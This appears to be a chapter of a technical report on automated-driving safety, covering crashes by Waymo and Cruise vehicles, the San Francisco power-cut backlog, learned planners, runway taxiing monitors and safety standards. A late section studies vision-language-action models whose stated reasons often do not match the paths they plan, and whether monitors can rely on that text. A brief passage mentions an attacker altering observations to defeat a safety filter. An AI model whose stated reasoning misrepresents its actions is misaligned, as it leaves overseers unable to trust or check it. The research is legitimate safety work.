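### Emergency braking and the collision in Santa Monica

If a hazard appears too close for a gentler response, the vehicle brakes as hard as it can. Zheng and colleagues use the term "inevitable failure set" for the states from which no command can prevent a failure. Once a vehicle is in one of these states, braking can only make the collision less severe.

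In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). IBTimes UK reports that the collision happened near a school, caused minor injuries to the child and led to an investigation.

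The energy of a moving car is ½mv², so for the same car the ratio depends only on the speeds:

(6/17)² ≈ 0.125.

The braking therefore reduced the speed by only about two-thirds but the impact energy by at least 87%. If mitigation meant only preventing collisions, this would count as a complete failure.

Waymo also claimed a "significant reduction in impact speed and severity" compared with an attentive human driver in the same situation. This comparison depends on the reaction time and approach speed that Waymo assumed for the hypothetical driver. A driver who reacted more slowly but had already slowed down beside the double-parked SUV might have done as well or better.

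The car probably came close to stopping in time. If it braked at 8 m/s², it travelled about 3.2 metres while slowing from 17 to 6 mph and needed less than another half metre to stop. Approaching about 1 mph more slowly would have prevented the collision. Emergency braking and cautious planning therefore complement each other, because a slightly lower approach speed can allow the brakes to prevent a collision that they would otherwise only make less severe.

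### Preparing a path to a stop

Emergency braking in a straight line can leave the car in a dangerous place. To reduce this risk, a vehicle can always keep a backup path to a safer place, such as the hard shoulder. In each planning cycle, the software looks for a path from the planned position to a safe stop and verifies that the path stays clear of other road users. The vehicle can carry out the next part of its normal plan only if the software finds such a path. Otherwise, it follows the last backup path it verified.

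This works because the vehicle only enters situations it has already found a way out of. According to Zheng and colleagues, the guarantee assumes that other road users behave as the software's model predicts, for example by obeying traffic rules. If they don't, the backup manoeuvre may itself cause a collision.

Zheng and colleagues mention a "Blind Safe Stop", a backup path that relies only on sensors for wheel speed and steering. It was tested for a power failure that cuts off all external positioning. Braking from 72 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 5 seconds and 50 metres. Over that distance, a one-degree error in heading moves the car about 0.9 metres sideways, enough to take a typical car out of its lane. A stored path can therefore guide a car for a few seconds without external positioning, but not much longer.

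Planners can also prepare for several outcomes at once. If a van hides the entrance to a crossing, the planner calculates one plan for the case where nobody appears and another for the case where somebody steps out. Both plans share the same first few metres, and the car chooses between them only when it has a clear view. At 40 km/h, it can keep its speed until about 13 metres before the crossing, because it can still make an emergency stop from there. This avoids both stopping at every parked van and slowing too late.

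### Whether stopping is safe

Despite its name, a "minimal risk condition" need not minimize risk. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the usual definition, from the engineering association SAE, requires only a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Törngren and colleagues say that simply stopping could be dangerous in a tunnel or the left lane of a highway.

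A robotaxi that stops in its lane can be hit from behind. A driver travelling at 100 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 106 metres to stop. If the robotaxi is standing just beyond a bend that limits the view to 80 metres, the driver will hit it unless there is room to swerve. Pulling over is safer for the traffic behind, but the car has to move again using the same sensors and software that may have just failed.

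A robotaxi operated by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, did this in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of the robotaxi in the next lane. Koopman reconstructed what followed from a investigation report that Cruise had commissioned and that remains partly redacted.

The woman entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but the car sent its braking command about half a second later and struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). It last correctly classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. The car still braked, because its software had detected an unidentified object in its path and treated it as a possible pedestrian. A front wheel then ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

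About a twentieth of a second later, the car began to pull over. Its collision detection had wrongly identified a side impact, and its software did not detect that she was underneath, although a camera showed her lower legs throughout. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. One wheel started to spin against the resistance of her body, which triggered a degraded mode, and the car gradually came to a final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact. Had this mode not been triggered, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

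The investigators found no hardware or software fault, which makes this a clear case of functional insufficiency. Two forms of mitigation, braking for an unidentified object and stopping when the wheel slipped, reduced the harm, but the pullover increased it. Pulling over might have been sensible after a minor side impact, because it would have cleared the lane. The car could not tell whether the manoeuvre was safe because it did not have a correct description of the scene.

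Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that a vehicle should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anybody who might be under it, is unambiguous. It recommends waiting for remote confirmation after a crash with a pedestrian. In the Cruise crash, remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, while it was still pulling over, and could see and hear what had happened. If the car had waited briefly, they could probably have kept it where it was. Koopman suspects that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to design its cars to move so soon after a crash, but the published reports do not establish this.

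### Remote assistance and the San Francisco power cut

Waiting for a remote assistant is a good rule for one car after a rare crash, but it is a weakness when hundreds of cars request help at once. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo had programmed its vehicles to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the vehicles sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm the decision. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) described cars stopping mid-ride, and videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

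ABC7 News reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, instead reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The two figures may describe the same events. If so, the number of vehicles was probably lower, because one vehicle can stop several times. There was roughly one long stoppage for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some vehicles may have stopped elsewhere.

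SFCTA reports that at least three stopped vehicles directly hindered emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that, in at least one case, emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes before reaching a Waymo representative.

Remote assistance that normally works can fail suddenly when requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them. Suppose 50 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 100 a minute. At 90 requests a minute, most cars get a prompt answer. At 150, the backlog grows by 50 every minute. After 20 minutes, 1,000 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait ten minutes. A developer who tested remote assistance on ordinary days would have measured short delays and had little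 warning of this backlog.

The requests were not independent, because the same power cut triggered them all. Smith adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stalled robotaxis blocked others, so the order in which assistants released them mattered. He also notes that assistants could not have helped if the power cut had brought down wireless communications, and speculates that cars might reject an assistant's advice as unsafe. Waymo's account supports a simpler explanation, a backlog of requests.

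Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, argues that the term "minimal risk condition" needs a minimum standard. He says that a vehicle that merely pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably should not be classed as able to manage without one. This seems reasonable. A single car waiting at a dark junction may pose little risk, but a company with hundreds of cars should judge the manoeuvre by what happens when they all perform it.

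During the power cut, Waymo paused its service and directed its vehicles to pull over and park, so that it could return them to depots in waves. It then began giving vehicles information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some checks by remote assistants. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the assistants had been correcting wrong decisions, which Waymo's account does not include. Human checks can also introduce errors, such as the remote assistant's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

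### Handing control to a human driver

If a vehicle has a driver, it can request that the driver take over. The driver has to notice the request, look at the road and understand the situation before they can respond properly. If this takes five seconds, a car at 60 km/h travels 83 metres, and a car at 130 km/h travels 181 metres. The car has to keep driving safely over that distance despite the problem that triggered the request.

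An inattentive driver may not take control in time. In the Tempe crash, Uber's operator looked up too late to prevent the collision, though one case is not enough to establish how long drivers usually need to take control.

Koopman nevertheless argues that a safety driver in the Cruise robotaxi could have prevented the dragging, and perhaps the first impact, by slowing down as the situation developed. The argument is stronger for the dragging, because an attentive driver would have felt the impact and might have held the car still with the brake pedal. Nobody could have acted in the twentieth of a second between the stop and the pullover, but even a late reaction could have shortened the seven seconds during which the car was moving or coming to rest.

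Handover therefore works better for problems the vehicle can predict, such as the end of its permitted stretch of motorway, than for sudden ones, such as a pedestrian it has just failed to detect. Zheng and colleagues describe systems that estimate the risk and the driver's intentions during a critical failure, and hand over only if the driver can take control safely. Others share control with the driver. After a tyre bursts on a highway, for example, one system gives the driver less influence over the steering the more they seem to be panicking, because a sudden jerk of the wheel could make the car unstable. If the driver does not respond, the vehicle still needs its own path to a stop.

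## Learned planners and end-to-end driving models

Many developers now train the planner as well as the perception system. The usual method is imitation learning, in which a model learns from recorded scenes to reproduce the paths human drivers took. Such a planner makes errors even when perception is accurate, and these errors differ from a detector's.

### How a learned planner errs

A planner often has no single correct answer to match. If a delivery van blocks half the lane, a driver can pass it or wait behind it, and both may be safe. The usual test nevertheless compares the planned path with the recorded one. If p_t is the planned position at step t, q_t the recorded position and T the number of steps, the average displacement error is

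ADE = (1/T) · Σ |p_t − q_t|.

When error is measured as distance from the human driver's path, a planner that waits where the driver passed has a larger error than one that passes a cyclist half a metre too close. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* that a path with a small error can still stall the vehicle or steer it into conflict with other road users.

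This is an open-loop test, because the planner's output never moves the vehicle. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the plan and the next scene depends on the result, so planning errors can compound. Failing to detect a pedestrian hardly changes the next camera image, but a planner that lets the vehicle drift 20 cm towards the kerb must continue from a position that human drivers rarely occupy. Its training data contain few examples of recovering from there, so it is more likely to err again.

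Suppose a planner has a chance ε of erring at each step in familiar situations. If an error did not affect later steps, the planner would make εT errors on average in T steps. In the worst case, one error takes the vehicle into unfamiliar situations where the planner errs at every later step, which gives an average of roughly εT²/2 errors while εT is small. For a ten-second drive at ten steps a second, with ε = 0.001, the averages are 0.1 and about 5. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first average and nearly quadruples the second. Real planners recover from many deviations, so their averages fall between the two.

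Developers can reduce compounding errors by artificially shifting the vehicle's recorded position and training the planner to return to the driver's path. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) did this with 300 hours of driving in and around San Francisco. As a side effect of the shifts, the planner sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic near traffic lights. It also cut corners and gave too little weight to the size of large vehicles, so its path could hit a bus. Perception had supplied the bus's dimensions, so a better detector would not have prevented that error.

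### Avoidance: closed-loop training and more data

Closed-loop training addresses compounding errors more directly. The planner drives in a simulator, encounters the results of its own mistakes and learns to recover from them. Reinforcement learning can do this without recorded driving by rewarding progress and penalising collisions. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a complement to pure imitation, which often produces planners that follow safety constraints poorly in closed loop.

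Results on nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates recorded traffic scenes and scores driving from 0 to 100, support this. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lists scores from tests in which the simulated traffic reacts to the vehicle. GIGAFLOW, which learned entirely by driving among copies of itself in simulation, scored 93.8. FlowDrive, the best imitation planner in the comparison, scored 85.4, and the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 92.1. GIGAFLOW and FlowDrive also differ in design, so the training method may not explain the whole gap between them. Reinforcement learning brings back the risk that a planner exploits a badly chosen reward or an unrealistic simulator.

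More data and computing also improve planners' closed-loop performance. In a 2025 study at Waymo, Baniodeh and colleagues tested planners of increasing size in 30-second simulated scenarios and found that failures fell roughly as a power law with the computing used in training. The best model size grew faster than the best amount of data as computing increased. By their exponents, a developer with ten times the computing should use a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many training examples.

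This is encouraging but does not show how fast crashes would fall. A scenario counted as a failure if the planner caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The fitted curve levels off at a constant, so some failures might remain however much computing developers add. Baniodeh and colleagues could not tell whether a similar levelling-off in training error came from the unpredictability of traffic, their limited data or information lost between perception and planner.

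Vitelli and colleagues found that more training data reduced some errors more than others. When they increased the training set from 5 to 300 hours, the average error four seconds ahead fell from 2.52 to 1.18 metres. Collisions fell only slowly, and the tendency to drive too slowly stopped improving. They attribute the slow driving to causal confusion, in which a model learns a pattern that accompanies good driving but does not cause it. For example, a stationary car in a recording usually stays stationary for the next moment, so a planner may learn never to set off.

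Rare situations remain difficult for learned planners. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) altered existing scenarios so that another road user behaved dangerously. Two published learned planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often than in the original scenarios, almost always by causing a collision with that road user. In one group of scenarios, where the other vehicle braked and the planner had to brake too, Flow Planner's failure rate was 58%, up from 9%, and Diffusion Planner's was 15%, up from 2%. The scenarios were deliberately hard, so these are not crash rates for ordinary roads.

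### Tolerance: several candidate paths and a separate selector

A vehicle can tolerate a bad path if it has a good one to choose instead. In the Waymo simulations, the planner generated 128 paths at every step. The software then chose the path y that minimised

average distance from y to all the paths − α · (progress of y − average progress),

where α sets how strongly it favours progress. This discards an isolated bad path because it lies far from the others. But all 128 paths come from one model, and if the model ignores the length of a bus, most of them may cut too close to it.

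Le Large and colleagues drew the candidates from different planners, PDM-Closed and an extended version of FlowDrive. At each step, their software rejects any path that it predicts will cause a collision within two seconds. It scores the remaining paths as

S = collision · road · direction · progress gate · (5 · progress + 7 · time to collision + 2 · comfort) / 14,

where every term lies between 0 and 1. A path that leaves the road completely scores zero, so comfort or speed can't compensate. If the software rejects both paths, the vehicle makes an emergency stop.

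In 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, the software rejected PDM-Closed's path in 0.45% of steps and FlowDrive's in 0.37%. In 83% of the steps where at least one path failed the check, the other passed, so the vehicle could drive on. Both paths failed in 197 of the 166,806 steps, compared with about 3 expected if the failures had been independent. A rule-based and a learned planner can therefore still fail in many of the same situations, much as Knight and Leveson's programs failed on the same inputs.

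Using two planners improved driving more than it reduced collisions. With the same check and emergency brake, FlowDrive alone caused 15 collisions, PDM-Closed alone caused 17 and the combination caused 16. The combination scored zero in 17 scenarios, compared with 23 and 28 for the single planners. In ten especially unusual scenarios with crashed cars in the road, each planner scored zero on its own, while the combination averaged 29.8. However, in four of the 14 types of ordinary scenario, the combination did slightly worse than the better planner because the selector sometimes chose the weaker path.

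### Checking a path against written rules

A planner's output is arguably easier to check than a detector's. A path is a list of positions and times, so software can place a rectangle the size of the vehicle at each position and calculate whether it overlaps another road user's rectangle or leaves the road. Engineers can write this rule down completely, whereas nobody can specify which pixel patterns show a pedestrian. The rule also applies however the planner produced the path.

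The checker's weak assumption is that its rectangles are correct. Their current positions come from perception and their future positions from a prediction, so an error in either can make the checker approve an unsafe path even when its geometry is correct. Suppose a woman is standing at the kerb and the checker assumes that everybody keeps their present speed. It will approve a path that passes two metres from her, but if she steps out at 1.5 m/s, she will be three metres into the road two seconds later.

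The checker also needs more than geometry to enforce some rules. It needs to know the light's colour to enforce a red light, and it may need to predict another driver's intentions to enforce right of way. A collision check also does not test whether the trip serves its purpose, and even the mission check that Tsai and Hariri added detected only 59% of the faulty route commands.

Vitelli and colleagues tested a broader set of rules. Their fallback layer rejects any path that is physically infeasible or would hit something, leave the road, run a red light or stop sign, or violate right of way. It then selects the acceptable path most similar to the rejected one from a set that includes alternatives for keeping speed, keeping distance and emergency stopping. By the definitions used here, replacing the path counts as tolerance if the vehicle drives on normally and as mitigation if it has to stop.

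Hu and colleagues started with VAD, an end-to-end model that also predicts how other road users will move. They added an optimiser that generates improved versions of VAD's path, a check that rejects versions passing within 5 cm of a predicted road user, and a radar-based brake. The table shows results with and without these additions, and the corresponding figures for the other two systems.

| Experiment | Collisions without | Collisions with | Progress without and with | Interventions |
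|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitelli and colleagues, simulation | 91.5 per 1,000 miles | 4.6 per 1,000 miles | Overly slow driving: 213.9 and 277.0 events per 1,000 miles | Fallback drove 7.9% of the time in a separate road test |
| Le Large and colleagues, 1,118 scenarios | 40 | 16 | Overall score: 92.8 and 94.2 | Emergency braking in 0.12% of steps |
| Hu and colleagues, 220 routes | 117 | 97 | Route completed: 55.7% and 71.5% | No overall figure |

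The collision counts are not comparable across rows because the studies define collisions differently. Vitelli and colleagues, for instance, counted any approach within 5 cm of an obstacle or road boundary. Within each row, the safeguards clearly reduced collisions. Le Large and colleagues attributed ten of their 16 remaining collisions to flaws in the benchmark, such as scenarios that begin just before an unavoidable crash, and two to the other road user. The last four came from the simple prediction of movement and from perception noise.

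The improvement in the third row is smaller partly because VAD often stood still, and a stationary vehicle seldom reaches the place where a collision might happen. Per kilometre, collisions fell from 8.19 to 5.62. Hu and colleagues also tested their system with parts removed on 36 routes. The full system had 10 collisions. Without the check on predicted road users, it had 17 over almost the same distance. Without the term that rewards progress, it had 2, but it completed 15 routes instead of 22.

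None of the three experiments counted needless interventions directly, but a rough estimate for the road test by Vitelli and colleagues suggests there may have been many. They drove a little over 150 miles in San Francisco, and the fallback drove for about 70 minutes of that, assuming an average speed of 10 miles per hour. At the unprotected planner's collision rate in simulation, there would be about 14 collisions over the 150 miles, or one per five minutes of fallback driving. Preventing a collision takes seconds, so the fallback must have spent most of its time on comfort limits, traffic rules or unnecessary caution.

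Hu and colleagues' software found no acceptable path in 11.2% of the situations examined when it checked only the most probable movement of each road user. When it checked every movement with a probability of at least 10%, the share rose to 22.6%. The stricter check covers more of what might happen, but the vehicle has to use its backup path about twice as often.

### When one model runs from sensors to path

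Much of the protection described earlier depends on a list of objects, which an end-to-end model need not produce. Suppose a model without such a list plans a path through the woman at the kerb. There is no box that radar data could override, no track to continue through missed frames and no estimated position to which a planner could add a margin. Engineers also can't tell from the path whether the model failed to detect her or predicted that she would wait, so they don't know which training data to add.

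Developers accept this loss because an object list also discards information. A box around a pedestrian does not show that she is looking at her phone, a detail that an end-to-end model can learn to use. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the limited information their planner received from perception capped its performance.

In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues flipped memory bits in two simulated driving systems. Bit flips are hardware faults, but the wrong outputs they cause spread through the vehicle as learned errors would. One system, Learning by Cheating, outputs five points that a controller joins into a path. It has no safety checks, and it crashed in every run in which a hazard arose. In one case, only one of the five points was wrong, and the car followed the resulting path into a wall.

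The other system, openpilot, returns control to the driver when its safety checks find a problem. With faults in its 50 most important weights, hazards arose in 22.7% of runs, but at most 0.5% ended in an accident. The two systems drove in different tests, and openpilot relies on a driver to take over, so the comparison is evidence for having some check but does not show which model is better.

Developers can restore some of the missing protection with **auxiliary outputs**, by training the model to output objects and their predicted movements alongside its path, as VAD does. The check on VAD's predictions prevented collisions. But these outputs come from the same network and sensors as the path, so if the path doesn't account for a pedestrian, the list of objects will probably omit that pedestrian too.

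A conventional stack running in parallel, with its own perception and planner, is more independent. It provides an object list to check the learned model against and a path to fall back on. It is hard to decide when the conventional stack should overrule the learned model. If it rejects every path it would not have chosen itself, the vehicle drives no better than the conventional stack, but the learned model keeps most of its advantage if the only paths rejected are those that break a firm rule, such as not driving into a solid object. The developer still has to build and maintain two systems.

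An independent obstacle check is cheaper. In the system by Hu and colleagues, a forward radar limits the speed v so that

0.4 · v + v² / 8 ≤ d − 2,

where d is the distance in metres to the nearest object ahead that the vehicle is approaching. For an object 15 metres away, the limit is 8.7 m/s, or 31 km/h. The radar needs no information about what the object is or what the learned model predicted. When the researchers removed the radar and the related braking functions, collisions on the 36 routes rose from 10 to 16. The check covers only a corridor straight ahead, so it does not slow the vehicle for a woman who is still on the pavement or for a red light.

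Computing time is another obstacle to adding safeguards. VAD needed 132 milliseconds per step on a powerful desktop computer, and the added path planning took another 100. A vehicle running at 20 steps a second has only 50 milliseconds for each step. The simulator paused until the calculations finished, but traffic on a real road would keep moving.

### Vision-language-action models and their stated reasons

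A vision-language-action model, a newer kind of end-to-end model, produces text as well as a path. For example, it might describe a pedestrian entering the crossing and a plan to slow down, then output a path. Experiments from 2026 give little support for relying on this text to diagnose errors or for having a monitor check it during the drive. Both uses assume that the text shows why the model chose the path.

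In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) changed the text before four models calculated their paths. For example, they replaced "nudge left" with "nudge right" without changing the camera images. To allow for sensitivity to wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They then compared the shift in the path with the shift caused by blanking the cameras.

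Reversing the decision stated in the text moved the path of Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 by 19% as much as blanking the cameras did, the largest effect of any edit that changed the text's meaning. The end of the path moved by about two metres on average, enough to take a car out of its lane. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), however, reports that the reasons had no measurable influence on Alpamayo-1.5's path. The results may differ because the two studies used different tests and thresholds. In both, images affected the path much more than the stated reasons did.

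Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unaltered reasons with the paths that followed. When AutoVLA's reason included going left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases. For Alpamayo-1.5, it did so in 71 of 155, which is no better than chance. The measure is crude because a car that nudges left around a lorry and then returns to its lane may end up on either side. AutoVLA's stated directions may also have included more full turns, which are easier to match.

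The models' reasons did change with the scene. When the researchers erased from the camera images an object that a model had named, the model's new text no longer mentioned it, but the path did not always follow the new text. A model can therefore describe the scene correctly and still plan a path that does not follow from its description.

Training can make a model's stated reasons more consistent with the path it plans. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one version of a model for path accuracy and another for both accuracy and consistency. A separate language model judged whether the scene, the reasons and the path all agreed. All three agreed in 43% of the first version's outputs and 61% of the second's, while the average path error rose only from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. The judge's verdicts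 matched those of the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the kind of consistency.

The benefit for safety is less certain. Foutter and colleagues added hazards such as a falling cyclist to 66 images. The version trained for consistency gave both a suitable reason and a matching path for five images (7.6%), compared with three (4.5%) for the version trained only for accuracy, a difference of only two images. The tests were also open loop, so they do not show whether more consistent reasons would prevent collisions.

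A mismatch between the text and the planned path could still serve as a warning, for example when the text states that the vehicle will yield but the path does not slow it down. At present, such warnings would be too frequent for the vehicle to brake each time, since 39% of outputs contained some inconsistency even after training for consistency. Agreement between the two does not prove safety either, because a model that fails to detect a pedestrian at the kerb can produce text stating that the road is clear and a matching path that continues ahead.

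## Combinations used in practice and expected by standards

Developers combine avoidance, tolerance and mitigation because each strategy handles errors that the others miss. The right combination depends on where the vehicle drives, whether someone is in the driver's seat and how safely the vehicle can stop.

### How developers divide the work

| | Waymo | Mobileye | BMW's traffic-jam system |
|---|---|---|---|
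| Avoidance | Limits by weather, place and type of road; software updates | Finding and removing reproducible errors | Use only in motorway traffic jams, up to 60 km/h |
| Tolerance | Cameras, lidar and radar; answers from remote assistants | A camera system and a separate radar-lidar system; a guardian that can switch plans | Fusion of all sensors; a fallback path if two single-sensor channels object |
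| Mitigation | Emergency braking, pulling over, pausing the whole fleet | Braking whenever the gap ahead becomes too small | Emergency braking |
| Human role | Nobody drives; assistants advise remotely | Depends on the vehicle | The driver takes over on request |
| Claim based on the developer's own account | Its car in Santa Monica braked better than an attentive human would have | The two systems seldom miss the same object | The failure rate calculated from a statistical model of the sensors |

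BMW's narrow ODD makes the other two strategies easier. An emergency stop, including half a second of reaction time, takes about 26 metres from 60 km/h and about 100 metres from 130 km/h. Stopping in a traffic jam is also less dangerous because the cars behind are moving slowly. But the narrow ODD also means that the driver has to drive for most of a motorway trip.

Waymo's cars travel across whole cities without a driver, so the company relies heavily on people and controls outside the car. It can keep the whole fleet off flood-prone roads, but shared controls can fail for every car at once, as the backlog of requests during the San Francisco power cut showed.

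Tesla has no lidar to detect objects that the cameras persistently miss, so it depends more on avoiding errors through data and training. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 is only a driving model, so its safety on the road depends on the ODD that a car maker sets and the checks and fallback that the car maker builds around it.

Researchers tested versions of one system for a taxiing aircraft with different kinds of protection. These experiments are more informative about how well layers of protection work together than a list of the layers, because a single condition, such as fog, may make all the layers fail.

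### An unproven network on a runway

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A handwritten controller turns these estimates into steering commands. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

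*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes flight-simulator tests of the taxiing system without a fallback. The tests varied the weather, the time of day and the starting position, which was up to 8 metres off the centreline. The aircraft had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline and then had to stay within that distance until the 30-second run ended. The researchers then retrained the network on the same number of images as before, chosen to cover more varied conditions.

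| Network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |

The original network did badly in dim morning light. It also erred on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture, and these errors disappeared when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator. When they gave the controller the true position in the failed runs, the controller met the requirement every time, so the network caused all the failures.

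Avoiding errors by choosing better training images cut runway departures by a factor of 15 without enlarging the training set. But about one run in 170 still left the runway, and the retrained network made errors where a second runway crossed the first and hid its markings. Because the runs began from difficult positions, this rate is a poor estimate for ordinary taxiing, but it is far too high to do without another layer of protection.

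Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes such a layer, built at the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace. The design does not require anyone to prove that the network is right. Conventional software estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in three other ways:

- from satellite-navigation speed, added up over time
- from the painted line, using ordinary edge and pattern detection
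- from measured acceleration, when neither of the others is available

Each method compensates for a weakness in another. For example, a speed error of 0.1 m/s adds up to a position error of 6 metres in a minute, so the software uses the painted line to reset the satellite-based position. A selector picks the most trustworthy estimate, and a "contingency manager" compares it with the safe limits and commands normal speed, slow or halt. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, which helps the aircraft return to normal speed after a temporary intervention.

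The slow command matters because it reduces needless stops. Suppose the aircraft is moving at 10 m/s, heading 10 degrees away from the centreline, and brakes at 2 m/s². It needs 25 metres to stop and drifts 4.3 metres sideways on the way. At 5 m/s it drifts only 1.1 metres. If the runway's edge is 10 metres from the centreline, the halt command must come before the aircraft is 5.7 metres from the centreline at the higher speed, but can wait until it is 8.9 metres away at the lower one. The network's estimate may improve before then, making the halt unnecessary.

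The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that both components meet those specifications. As with ACAS Xu, the proofs do not protect against wrong sensor readings.

The team tested the design by deliberately using badly trained networks. One, trained only on morning images, steered the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and another, trained only on afternoon images, steered it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. According to the project website Assured Autonomy, the demonstration ran on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. These tests show convincingly that the mechanism can work, but they do not establish how often it does, because Cofer does not report the number of runs or needless stops.

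Cofer also asks whether engineers can always define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network itself. They can on a runway, because a painted line and a known position are enough, but no equally simple method can confirm that a street contains no pedestrians.

### Other protections for the same task

A monitor can also learn to recognise images likely to lead to failure. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, first calculated the positions and headings from which TaxiNet would eventually steer the aircraft off the runway in the morning, in the evening and at night, under clear and overcast skies. They then used images from those states to train a failure detector, which switches to a fallback controller.

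This method targets dangerous errors rather than all errors. If the network overestimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, the aircraft only turns back more sharply, but if the network mistakes which side of the line the aircraft is on, the aircraft turns towards the edge. The detector outperformed monitors that flagged large prediction errors or high uncertainty. However, it was itself trained on simulated scenes, so it may miss kinds of failure that the simulator never produced.

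*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts what the aircraft may do. Conformal prediction turns the network's single estimate into a set of plausible positions. A "shield" allows a left turn, a right turn or straight travel only if that action is acceptable for every position in the set. For example, if the aircraft might be near the left edge, the shield forbids a left turn even if the most likely position is in the middle.

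The drawback is that the shield sometimes forbids every action. If the plausible positions include both edges, it may forbid both turns, and going straight may be unsafe too. Scarbro and colleagues call this a stuck state and suggest that the system could then abort or hand over to a person. With this shield, the system was less likely to reach an unsafe state than with a shield that treated the network's estimate as exact.

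Small permitted risks also add up. For an aircraft with perfect perception that never gets stuck, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)^n,

where λ is the risk that the shield accepts for each action. With λ = 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 9.5%. To bring it down to 1%, λ has to be about 0.0001. With imperfect perception, the authors aim only for a weaker guarantee about each single action.

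Even a sound safety guarantee holds only under the conditions it assumes. For most starting positions, a simple taxiing controller provably keeps the aircraft safe under normal conditions. But *GUARDIAN* (2026) shows a simulated aircraft leaving its safe region when an attacker slightly alters its observations and no safety filter intervenes.

All these designs benefit from low speed and a task with few dimensions, and most also benefit from being able to stop. Stopping on an active runway can still endanger other aircraft, so Collins tried to limit unnecessary stops. A car on a motorway moves several times faster among other vehicles, so its fallback usually has to keep steering until it can stop.

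### What the standards ask for

Four documents cover different parts of the safety argument for a road vehicle. All the examples in the table involve a car approaching a stop sign.

| Document | Main subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | A software bug deletes the detected sign |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficiencies when nothing is broken | Fog hides the sign from a working camera |
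| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components | The network needs a stated detection rate, suitable data and tests |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for the whole vehicle | Evidence has to support the claim that the car stops reliably at stop signs |

The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 for AI malfunctions and ISO 21448 for AI insufficiencies. It applies both to AI that performs a driving function and to AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so a learned monitor needs its own safety requirements. It also covers components that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

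The draft covers every stage of a learned component's life, from requirements and data to testing, field monitoring and retraining, but leaves hazard analysis to vehicle-level engineering. It sets out principles for a project's own safety argument instead of detailed technical requirements, on the grounds that AI varies too widely and changes too quickly. This is reasonable, but it means two developers can both follow the document and accept quite different error rates.

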